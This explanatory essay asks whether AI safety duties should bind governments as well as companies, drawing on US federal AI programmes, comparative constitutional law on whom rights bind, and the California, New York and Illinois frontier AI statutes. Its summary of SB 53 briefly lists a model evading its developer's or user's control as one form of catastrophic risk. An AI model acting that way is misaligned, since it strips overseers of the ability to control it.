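# Whether AI Safety Obligations Should Bind Governments as Well as Private Developers

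## What it means for a safety duty to bind a government

An AI safety obligation is a legal duty to assess, reduce, report or disclose the dangers of an AI system. Legislators have written most of these duties for companies, especially those that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments also train AI models, and they buy and run them in welfare offices, police stations and armies. People who work on AI law disagree about whether the same duties should apply to governments. They disagree partly about what governments do with AI, and partly about what it would mean for a state to owe a duty that it writes and enforces itself.

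Five duties come up again and again:

- **Testing.** The developer, or an outside evaluator, checks whether a model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.
- **Incident reporting.** Whoever builds or runs a system tells an authority, within a fixed time, that it has caused harm or nearly done so.
- **Security of model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, so the holder must guard them against theft.
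- **Published safety plans.** The developer sets out in advance which dangers it looks for and what it will do on finding one.
- **Limits on use.** The law forbids or restricts certain applications, whoever built the model.

Limits on use differ from the other duties because they concern what someone does with a model, not how anyone built, checked or secured it. They also matter most for governments. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that states will use frontier AI in fields where they alone hold power, such as the military, intelligence and punitive law enforcement.

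### Developer, deployer, buyer, tester

A government can train, use, or buy AI models, and it can test and regulate models built by others. A duty that applies to one of these roles may not apply to the others, so a law can bind a government when it deploys a model but not when it develops one.

The Genesis Mission is the main American example of a government as **developer**, meaning whoever trains a model. President Trump created it in November 2025 through an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which instructs the Department of Energy to train "scientific foundation models" on federal data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade. In October 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission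 Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and put the first year's total at 297 projects. Los Alamos and Sandia, both nuclear weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects, and *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes the whole programme as worth $5 billion. The October awards cover work such as enzyme design and running particle accelerators. These uses are very different from a general-purpose chatbot, but a model that designs biological molecules may need safety testing of its own.

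A **deployer** uses a system in its own work, whoever trained it. The Pentagon is a very large deployer through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. The platform added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). In September a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). A day later Graham reported a higher count from another official (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The two counts are hard to reconcile, but by either one, more than half the workforce has used the platform.

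Much of this use is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, but the official whom Harper quotes said that frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks. The same official recalled that when the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. The military has since moved from its own small models towards large commercial ones, so a law requiring OpenAI to test its models now indirectly affects some of the AI that soldiers use.

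As a buyer, a government can put duties on its suppliers by contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, has a clause for AI contracts that took effect on October 19, 2026. The seller must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service (law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The seller must also tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, and the government may run its own assessments and suspend use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

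Sellers owe these duties to the agencies that buy from them. A company that sells the government a chatbot, for example, must report the chatbot's failings. Agencies owe sellers much less. They can also use AI to help choose among bidders, and Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no federal acquisition rule governs how they do it, which leaves a company with no such rule to rely on if an agency's chatbot marks down its bid.

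Finally, a government can be a **tester or regulator**. The American testing body, a small division of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts that at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The American body has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

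In the United States, government testing of companies' models is largely voluntary. Through an executive order, the government asks developers to let it preview powerful models before public release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Early access also makes it harder to distinguish testing a model from using it. Forethought observes that parts of the government will have frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do.

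In practice the roles overlap. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). If a national laboratory trains a model using donated computing time and a company's software, it is not obvious which party a law should treat as the developer.

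### How a law can miss the state

The simplest way to leave governments out of a safety duty is to name only private actors. If a statute defines a developer as a company or other non-governmental body, it doesn't cover an energy ministry that trains the same model as a company with the same computing power. American state laws on frontier models exclude governments mainly through such definitions.

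A law may instead exclude systems by purpose. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike a rule that binds only private actors, this kind of exclusion exempts private arms manufacturers along with the army, but still covers welfare offices. It also creates a problem with dual-use systems, which serve both civilian and military or security purposes, because the law may cover a model in one use and not in another.

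Sometimes a law excludes the state unintentionally because its definitions do not fit a public body. If a law applies only to developers with annual revenue above a certain figure, it may not cover a national laboratory, which is funded by appropriations and may have no revenue in the relevant sense. If the duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, they may not apply to an agency that trains one purely for its own staff. Private contractors run the American laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia on the government's behalf, and a court could plausibly treat such a contractor as a company or as an arm of the state. Whether the duty applies would depend on that decision.

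Other laws apply to the state, but nobody can enforce them against it. A fine on a ministry moves public money from one account to another. The prosecutor may answer to the same executive as the agency at fault. Many legal systems also keep some form of sovereign exemption, which frees the state from a law, or from its enforcement, because it is the state. Secrecy makes enforcement even harder, because people outside the agency can't complain about a breach they don't know about. Forethought argues that suppliers are poorly placed to provide oversight, since government contracts often require them to retain no data, and that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to do so.

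In federal systems, state legislatures face another obstacle that better drafting cannot remove. Under the American doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government without its consent. Even if California removed every exemption from its AI laws, they would still not apply to the Pentagon.

A legislature with the power to bind the agency can fix a definition that is too narrow, or an exemption that is too broad, by amending the text of the law. But to make a duty enforceable, it has to create or empower a body, such as a court, an auditor or an inspector, that has access to the system and enough independence to act on what it finds.

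### Degrees of obligation

A rule that covers the state can bind it firmly or very loosely, depending mostly on who can withdraw the rule and who can make the government comply. The table lists the forms such a rule can take, from firmest to loosest.

| Form of the duty | Who can withdraw it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute that courts enforce | The legislature | Regulators or affected people, in court | The US Freedom of Information Act, under which a requester can sue an agency for records |
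| Statute without penalties | The legislature | Legislators and auditors, through questions and publicity | A typical duty to report to Congress |
| Internal directive | The executive | Superiors inside the executive | The Genesis Mission order |
| Statement of principle | Whoever made it | Nobody | A promise in a White House fact sheet |

Most American rules on the government's own development and military use of AI fall in the lower half. The Genesis Mission order, for example, is an internal directive that requires the Secretary of Energy to run the computing platform to federal security standards, vet its users and report to the President every year. The report must cover things like research results, partnerships and the platform's capabilities, but it need not cover the dangers of the models. Under section 7(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party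 against the United States", so an outsider could not use it to take the department to court for skipping the vetting.

Directives are also easy to replace. In 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. Forethought makes the same point about autonomous weapons, which only a Pentagon directive governs in the United States. The GSA's contract clause is also easy to replace for now, because it took effect as a departure from the agency's ordinary regulations and remains policy only until the GSA withdraws it or puts it through formal rulemaking.

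The White House fact sheet also contains a bare principle, a promise that the national security agencies "will never develop or deploy AI to censor free speech" or to conduct unlawful surveillance of Americans. Because of the word "unlawful", existing surveillance law determines which surveillance the promise rules out.

Directives still have some value. Officials usually follow orders, and a directive can reach classified work that a court would struggle to examine. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon spent months on security testing before it approved ChatGPT for unclassified work. Security testing is narrower than testing for dangerous capabilities, but no outside plaintiff had to force the Pentagon to do it. The worry is that the people who can rewrite directives may do so when compliance becomes inconvenient for them.

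Companies' federal safety duties in the United States do not rank very high on the same scale either. The government's testing framework is voluntary, and ABC News reports that in September 2026 the president asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A demand that governments owe "the same" duties as companies can therefore be strong or weak, depending on which company duties it refers to.

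### One model, four users

Suppose a company trains a model and licenses identical copies to four customers, who each run it on their own machines. An insurer uses it to check claims, a welfare office to flag benefit payments that may be fraudulent, a police force to match names against a list of suspects, and an army to search intercepted messages for people it may want to target. Every copy confuses people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

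The fault delays payments to some of the insurer's customers, who can complain, sue or move to another insurer. A welfare claimant can appeal but has no other provider to turn to, and may go without rent money in the meantime. The same fault could lead the police to arrest the wrong person, who would at least have a chance of learning why in court, or the army to kill the wrong person, whose family might never find out that software was involved.

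It seems right, at least as a starting point, for limits on use to get stricter as one moves from the insurer to the army, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the other duties. A thief would get the same weights from the insurer as from the army, so the case for guarding them hardly depends on who the user is. Good testing by the developer might catch the fault once for all four customers, provided that the tests resemble what each of them does with the model. Incident reports are useful largely because they can warn other users. A report from the insurer could warn the police, but a report that the army classifies warns nobody outside it. Whether safety duties should bind governments may therefore depend on the duty, and someone could consistently want identical rules for governments and companies on weight security but quite different ones on disclosure.

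Constitutional lawyers say a rule has *vertical application* when it governs relations between the state and private persons, so that the state owes the duty. In this example, the welfare office, the police and the army would owe duties of this kind. A rule has *horizontal application* when it governs relations between private persons, such as the insurer and its customers. Most constitutional rights started out vertical, and the long argument has been over whether to extend them to powerful private parties. In AI safety law, most duties began with companies, and the argument is over whether to extend them to the state.

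## Whom constitutional rights bind in different countries

Courts have argued for well over a century about whether constitutional rights bind anyone besides the state. Few countries have settled on yes or no because, as Gardbaum (2003) explained in *The "horizontal effect" of constitutional rights*, a constitution that imposes duties only on the state can still change what private people may lawfully do to one another. It does so by governing the contract, property and employment law they rely on.

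Gardbaum distinguishes four positions. To see how they differ, suppose a private employer dismisses a worker over a political post, and employment law allows it.

| Position | How the constitution helps the worker |
|---|---|
| No horizontal effect | It doesn't. Rights apply only to the law that governs dealings between people and the state. |
| Weak indirect effect | The judge must keep free speech in mind when interpreting employment law. |
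| Strong indirect effect | The judge can strike down the rule that allows the dismissal. |
| Direct effect | The worker can sue the employer for violating the right to free speech. |

The employer owes the worker a constitutional duty only under direct effect. Otherwise, a country's place on the range depends on a few technical questions, such as whether rights bind the courts as well as the legislature and the executive, and whether they apply to common law, the law that judges make.

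### The United States

American constitutional law is mainly vertical. Under the state action doctrine, most constitutional rights restrain only government and private parties whose acts count as the government's. The doctrine stems from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), five cases under the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which made it an offence to turn people away from inns, trains and theatres because of their race. One was a claim against a railroad whose conductor had kept a Black woman out of the ladies' car. Eight of the nine justices held that Congress had no power to impose the ban on private businesses in the states. Congress had relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids any *state* to deny people the equal protection of the laws, and the majority concluded that the amendment did not cover "individual invasion of individual rights".

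The justices left open whether Congress could instead use its power over interstate commerce. Congress used that power in 1964 to ban racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants, and the Court upheld the law. The state action doctrine limits who owes constitutional duties, but legislators can often impose similar duties on companies by statute.

In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held that private agreements to keep people out of housing because of their race did not by themselves violate the Constitution, but that a state court's enforcement of them was state action that violated the equal protection clause. The Shelleys, a Black couple, had bought a house on a St. Louis street where the owners had agreed in 1911 to keep out Black and Asian residents, and a neighbour sued to remove them. In a companion case from Michigan, which Educating for Democracy (2021) reproduces,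 a court had given the buyers ninety days to leave.

A broad reading of *Shelley* would turn almost any private dispute into state action, because a court can enforce the result. A host who called the police about an unwelcome guest might need a constitutional justification. American courts have mostly declined to go that far. Gardbaum would stop looking for state action in such cases. He argues that every law is subject to the Constitution, including the law that two private parties invoke against each other, so the only question is whether that law violates it. He points to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which a public official, acting in a private capacity, sued a newspaper for libel. The First Amendment limited the libel law the official was using, even though it didn't bind the official.

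On this reading, the United States is more horizontal than Canada and at least as horizontal as Germany, although most comparative lawyers still consider it the model of a vertical system. *State Action Doctrine and the Logic of Constitutional Containment* (Mathews 2017) argues that the doctrine leaves some horizontal effect in place and lets the Supreme Court decide when it applies. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because few private laws will fail if the rights themselves are narrow, even if every such law is open to challenge. Equal protection, for instance, would be narrow if it forbade only intentional discrimination.

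The most relevant case for AI suppliers is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run the public-access channels on a cable system. The non-profit barred two producers, who sued it under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. The majority held that performing a public function makes a private body a state actor only if government has "traditionally and exclusively performed the function" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Kavanaugh decision rejects First Amendment claim against public access channel*). A government licence, contract or monopoly is not enough, according to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A developer therefore doesn't take on constitutional duties just by selling a model to the Pentagon.

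Social media has somewhat strained the doctrine. *How to Tame the 'Digital' Shrew* (2025) notes that an appeals court held that President Trump could not block critics from a Twitter account that served as a public forum, although Twitter itself could have removed their comments freely. The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside because the dispute had become moot. Texas then tried to forbid "viewpoint discrimination" by platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), as Haupt notes in *Democratic Self-Defense*, the Supreme Court responded that the state had taken a phrase the Court uses for what governments cannot do and applied it to private companies.

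### Germany and Canada

Germany's approach comes from a 1958 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court. In 1950 Erich Lüth, who ran the press office of the city-state of Hamburg, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The film companies won an injunction under a clause of the Civil Code against deliberately harming others in a way that offends good morals. The Constitutional Court overturned the injunction. It reasoned that the rights in the Basic Law, the German constitution, also express values for the whole legal order, so a civil judge applying a vague term like "good morals" must take free speech into account. The judge therefore owed Lüth a constitutional duty, although the film companies did not. Gardbaum (2011) observes in *The structure and scope of constitutional rights* that the vast majority of successful constitutional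 complaints in Germany are against lower courts.

Canada gives constitutional rights a more limited role in private law. In *Dolphin Delivery* (1986), a union planned to picket a Vancouver courier firm that it believed was helping an employer in a labour dispute. The courier obtained an injunction under the common law, and the union invoked freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Supreme Court of Canada let the injunction stand. It held that the Charter applies to legislatures and governments, and that a court order in a private lawsuit does not count as government action for Charter purposes, which is nearly the opposite of *Shelley*. The judges added that courts should still develop the common law in line with the Charter's values. If the courier had relied on a statute, the Charter would have applied to that statute.

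### South Africa and India

South Africa's constitution goes further by expressly allowing rights to bind private parties. Under section 8(2), a right binds a private person or company "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. Section 8(3) directs courts to give effect to the right by applying the common law or, where necessary, developing it.

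In the *Juma Musjid* case (2011), the Constitutional Court applied the same right to a private trust and a provincial government but gave them different duties. The trust wanted to evict a public school from its land. The court held that the trust had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to a basic education, while the provincial government kept the duty to provide that education.

In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), India's Supreme Court interpreted the constitution as giving some rights direct effect against private parties. The case arose after a state minister publicly dismissed a 2016 gang rape as a political conspiracy, and it grew into a general inquiry into speech, dignity and legal duties. Four of the five judges held that people can enforce Articles 19 and 21 against persons other than the state. Article 19 protects freedoms such as speech, and Article 21 protects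 life and personal liberty. Justice Nagarathna disagreed and would mostly have left claims against private parties to ordinary law. The ruling is broad but hard to apply because the majority gave little guidance on which private parties owe which duties.

### Directives in EU law

In these countries, the dispute is about whether rights that bind the state should also bind private parties. EU law has a rule that binds the state but not private firms, even though the duty is ordinary regulation. A directive requires member states to pass a national law by a deadline. A missed deadline raises the question of whether anyone can rely on the directive until the state passes that law.

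Helen Marshall, a dietician, worked for a British public health authority that dismissed her at 62 because women there had to retire earlier than men. A European directive forbade sex discrimination in working conditions, but British law still allowed different retirement ages. The Court of Justice held in *Marshall* (1986) that she could rely on the directive against the authority because it was part of the state. An employee of a private hospital could not have done so. The Court reasoned that a state should not benefit from its own failure to legislate, whether it acts as an employer or as a public authority. Britain objected that this treated public and private employees differently. The Court replied that a state could easily avoid the difference by implementing the directive.

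In *Faccini Dori* (1994) the Court refused to go further. Paola Faccini Dori had signed a contract near Milan's central station for an English correspondence course and then tried to cancel. A directive gave consumers the right to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not implemented it, so she could not use it against the seller. She could ask the Italian courts to interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from Italy.

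Whether a directive can bind a body then depends on what counts as the state. Under the test in *Foster v. British Gas* (1990), a body counts, whatever its legal form, if the state has made it responsible for a public service under state control and given it special powers for that purpose. In *Farrell v. Whitty* (2017), the Court clarified that a body need not meet all of these conditions. A European counterpart of the contractors that run Los Alamos might well pass, but a company that licenses a chatbot to a ministry probably wouldn't.

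### The duty to protect

A state can also violate rights by doing too little to protect people from each other. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). A man had sexually abused a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability in a private care home. Dutch law required the victim to file the complaint herself. She was unable to do so, and the law did not accept her father's complaint, so prosecutors could not charge the man. The Court held that the Netherlands had failed to respect her private life by leaving this gap in its criminal law.

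*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) extended the duty to policing. After months of warning signs, a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot him and killed his father. The Court held that a state violates the right to life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to identified people and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It found that the police had not breached this duty. The test gives governments considerable discretion, as is typical. Gardbaum notes that courts usually ask only whether a state acted reasonably in protecting people, a milder standard than the one they apply when the state itself interferes with a right.

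American courts largely reject a constitutional duty to protect people from each other. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a county welfare department did not violate the Constitution by failing to protect a young boy, Joshua DeShaney, from his father. The department had received repeated complaints that the father was beating Joshua and took various steps, but left him at home. The father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court reasoned that the due process clause is "a limitation on the State's power to act" (quoted in Center for HIV Law and Policy, 1989) and does not guarantee safety from other people.

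Under these rulings, a European government that ignored a serious known danger from a company's AI model might violate human rights law, so it may have a duty to regulate AI companies. In the United States, the due process clause leaves Congress free to regulate them or not.

### When a supplier counts as the state

*DeShaney* has an exception for people in custody. When the state locks someone up, it must take some responsibility for that person's safety, even if it hires someone else to provide the care. In *West v. Atkins* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a private doctor under contract to treat prisoners in North Carolina was a state actor. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argue that some companies selling AI to governments are state actors too.

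Some scholars distinguish companies that sell tools officials use to carry out their own judgements, such as word processors, from companies whose products make the judgement, such as systems for deciding who has committed benefit fraud. Under existing doctrine, a court could treat the second kind of company as a state actor on any of three grounds: it performs a function that traditionally and exclusively belongs to the state, the state directs or compels its conduct, or it acts jointly with the state.

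Michigan spent $47 million on a system called MiDAS that searched for discrepancies in the records of people on unemployment benefits. It sent those it flagged a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to accounts they no longer used. Anyone who failed to answer within ten days, or answered yes to certain questions, was found to have committed fraud by default and faced heavy penalties. MiDAS made more than 22,000 fraud findings, and 93% were wrong.

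In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, claimants sued the software companies as well as state officials. SAS argued that it was merely a contractor that had supplied software. The judge noted that SAS's contract also made it responsible for configuring the system, testing it and repairing its defects, and allowed the constitutional claims against SAS and another supplier, CSG, to proceed. The same ruling dismissed the negligence and product liability claims against the companies under Michigan law, so only the constitutional claims against them remained.

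Crawford and Schultz think the case for this approach is strongest when the agency can't repair the system itself, when little other law regulates the supplier, or when trade secrecy hides the explanation. In Houston, teachers sued their school district over software that graded them, and nobody who worked for the district could explain the scores. SAS, which supplied the software, let only one expert examine it, at a SAS office, on a SAS laptop, with a pen and paper.

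The argument has serious difficulties. The *Cahoo* ruling came early in the case and assumed that the claimants' allegations were true. Under *Halleck*, few functions count as traditionally and exclusively governmental, and a defendant could argue that investigating fraud isn't one of them because private insurers also do it. Crawford and Schultz answer that *West* depended on whether the prisoner could get treatment elsewhere. That reading would help people on benefits, who can't choose another welfare office. But the *Halleck* majority looked at who has historically performed a function, and a court that did the same might not consider whether the claimant had a choice.

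They also exclude general-purpose software, and "even general-purpose AI", from their proposal, so much of what the Pentagon now offers on GenAI.mil would fall outside it. A company that adapted one of the same models to rank welfare claimants might be covered, but nobody has worked out how much adaptation that would take. Federal suppliers have a further defence. The statute behind *Cahoo* covers people who act under the authority of state law, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to allow a comparable damages claim against a private company running a facility for the federal government.

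Even if courts in every country accepted the argument, it would only make suppliers liable for violations of rights. It would not require anyone to test a model in advance, secure its weights or report its failures, and the agency using the model would have no new duties.

### Reversing the argument

*How to Tame the 'Digital' Shrew* points out that John Locke's natural rights bound everyone, and that constitutions came to concentrate on the state as it accumulated power over its citizens. Advocates of horizontal rights, which bind private parties, now say that some companies have comparable power and should owe comparable duties. AI safety law began with companies, so the question there is whether governments should owe the same duties.

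Constitutional lawyers have given reasons for treating the state and private parties differently. Some of these reasons support exempting private parties from duties that bind the state, but not exempting the state from duties that bind private parties. So the principle that duties should follow the power to do harm does not by itself settle both whether constitutional rights should bind private parties and whether AI safety obligations should bind governments.

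The oldest reason for binding the state is its monopoly on force. A state can lawfully arrest people, imprison them and kill them in war. This reason also applies to AI rules that bind companies but exempt governments, and it is arguably stronger there, since it makes little sense to restrict an insurer's use of a faulty matching system and exempt the police. Legislatures give armies powers that they deny to companies, and an army may have good reason to use a model in ways that a company may not. That supports different limits on the army's use of models, but it is a poor reason for having no limits.

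The argument from private liberty, by contrast, does not apply to government agencies. This argument, the standard defence of vertical rights, is that people need an area of life in which they can choose their friends, opinions and business partners without justifying themselves to a judge. Critics reply that ordinary law already regulates private choices, so it is unclear why constitutional law should be especially threatening. Whichever side is right, a company can object that a testing rule restricts its freedom to do business or to publish, while an agency can object only that the rule would make its work slower, more expensive or less secret. These harms to the public may be large, but a legislature can weigh them like any other drawback of a policy. Public universities are a partial exception, since their researchers may have academic freedom of their own.

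Whether democratic mandate counts for or against a duty depends on who imposes it. The law professor Huhn defends the state action doctrine because it lets the people decide, through legislation, what principles should govern private life. If judges extended constitutional rights to every employer and landlord, they would take many of those decisions away from voters. An AI safety statute comes from an elected legislature, so applying it to an agency takes no decisions away from voters. It may take some away from an elected president, who can also claim a mandate, and the dispute is then about the separation of powers.

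A softer version of the mandate argument is that governments need less regulation than companies because voters can remove them from office. This has some force for a chatbot on a city's website, which residents can try for themselves, but very little for a classified targeting system, whose failures voters may never hear about.

Public bodies differ in their ability to pay for and comply with safety obligations. Constitutional duties can be too heavy for private individuals, which is one reason South African judges must consider the nature of a duty before imposing it on them. The Pentagon can't plausibly claim to be unable to test AI systems, but a town council can, and so can many agencies that have plenty of money but don't understand what they have bought. In Arkansas, new software cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Crawford and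 Schultz report that the state knew very little about how the code worked or where its mistakes were.

This suggests dividing duties by knowledge, much as *Juma Musjid* divided them by function. The supplier is usually better placed to test a model and explain its defects, whoever the customer is. The agency knows which decisions it made with the model and whom they affected, but the supplier may not, so incident reporting would work badly if it bound only suppliers.

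### A regulatory duty is not an individual right

The reversal helps to sort reasons, but an AI safety obligation differs in kind from a constitutional right. A right belongs to someone who can complain when it is violated, such as a person the police wrongly arrest because of a faulty match. If an agency stores model weights carelessly, no particular person has lost anything yet, and American federal courts generally hear only people who can show a concrete injury. If safety obligations copied the structure of rights, no one could enforce some of the most important ones.

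Rights also tend to help people after they have been harmed, whereas safety testing is supposed to find faults beforehand. The people whose care Arkansas and Idaho had cut went to court and stopped the programmes without any AI safety statute, because governments owe people due process. This gives them an advantage over a company's customers, and it means that a government exempt from an AI law still has other legal duties. But the people affected had already lost hours of care, and Crawford and Schultz found that the rulings gave them little protection against similar systems elsewhere.

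The duty to protect comes closer, since it can require precautions. *Osman* is a poor fit for the largest AI risks, because nobody can identify in advance the victims of a stolen model or a released pathogen. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is more promising. It concerned a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993, which killed 39 people who lived beside the tip, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must have rules to protect life in dangerous activities, "whether public or not". A lawyer could argue from this that a European state which regulates dangerous AI models in private laboratories must also regulate them in its own. The lawyer would have to show that the danger to life is real and known, as it was at the tip, but experts dispute this for many frontier risks.

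Extending AI safety obligations to governments would also fall more to legislators than to judges. The German judges in *Lüth* could bring free speech into private law because the Civil Code contained a vague phrase that needed interpretation. A judge has much less room to interpret a statute that defines a developer as a company. Legislators can change that definition without any theory of vertical and horizontal effect, though they face obstacles such as intergovernmental immunity.

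A few constitutions contain a duty that looks more like a safety obligation than a classic right. *No State Actor, No Problem* (Chèvere-Lugo, 2025) describes a provision in Montana's constitution that requires "the State and each person" to maintain and improve a clean and healthful environment. In 2001 Montana's supreme court applied it to a private land sale that would have required drilling a well near polluted groundwater. Because the provision explicitly covers private persons as well as the state, the court did not have to extend a government duty to private parties.

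## Why American frontier AI laws reach companies and not governments

Montana's environmental clause binds the state as well as "each person", but the three American statutes on frontier AI bind only a "person", and much of what they leave out depends on how courts read that word. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version, closely modelled on California's law, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Congress has passed no comparable law.

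### Who counts as a frontier developer

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an archived copy of the California statute, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 32,000 chips would reach that threshold in about three months. Governments can afford computing on this scale, and in October 2025 the Energy Department and Nvidia announced a machine with 100,000 newer chips for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

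Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to a death. Heavier duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from their internal use of their models.

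Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

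New York and Illinois share nearly all of this wording. The table shows the main differences, based on the California text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "person" | None | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies | Same as New York |
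| Public or academic bodies exempt by name | None | The Empire AI consortium, and universities doing academic AI research | None |
| Clash with a federal contract | The contract prevails | No provision | No provision |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The penalty clauses cover only large developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million after a first violation. The version of SB 315 that passed the Illinois Senate has the same figures as New York's law. A smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under these clauses, so its duties resemble the weaker kind, where legislators can complain about a breach but not punish it. A public laboratory funded by appropriations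 would probably also avoid these penalties even if "person" covered it, because it could spend billions of dollars on computing and still have too little revenue to count as large.

*Deploying* a model means making it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. Lending a model to someone also doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

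The three laws regulate developers of frontier AI, not its users. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that organisations that only use, license or host other people's models are not frontier developers. The Pentagon would therefore have no duties under these laws for running ChatGPT on GenAI.mil even if it were a private company, just as a private insurer running the same software has none. People who object that these laws exempt the government's *use* of AI are objecting to the choice to regulate developers, which leaves out almost every user in the country.

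### Whether a government is a "person"

New York and Illinois exclude governments through their definitions. Both list entities such as individuals, firms and corporations, and end with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything earlier on the list is also nongovernmental, so a state agency would not easily qualify as an "association" or a "corporation".

The definition can still cover bodies that receive public money. Empire AI, which New York launched in 2024 with state funds and private donations, is a non-profit consortium of universities and research institutes that share a computing centre in Buffalo. It might well count as nongovernmental, which would explain why legislators exempted it separately. The article exempts everything Empire AI does, but it exempts colleges only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's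 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm briefing, notes that California has no carve-out for academic institutions.

Whether California's SB 53 covers governments depends on how judges read "person", which the law leaves undefined. American courts generally presume that the word excludes the government itself. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail owned a patent on a way of handling undeliverable letters and sued the Postal Service for using it. The Postal Service then asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent, through a procedure that Congress had opened to any "person" other than the owner. The Patent Office ruled for the Postal Service, but the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Postal Service was not a "person" and could not use the procedure.

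The Postal Service had argued that the presumption should be weak when the government would benefit from being a "person", and strong only when it would face liability. The majority disagreed and applied the presumption to benefits as well, requiring "some affirmative showing of statutory intent to the contrary" to overcome it. An AI safety duty is a burden, so an agency resisting one would have a stronger case than the Postal Service had.

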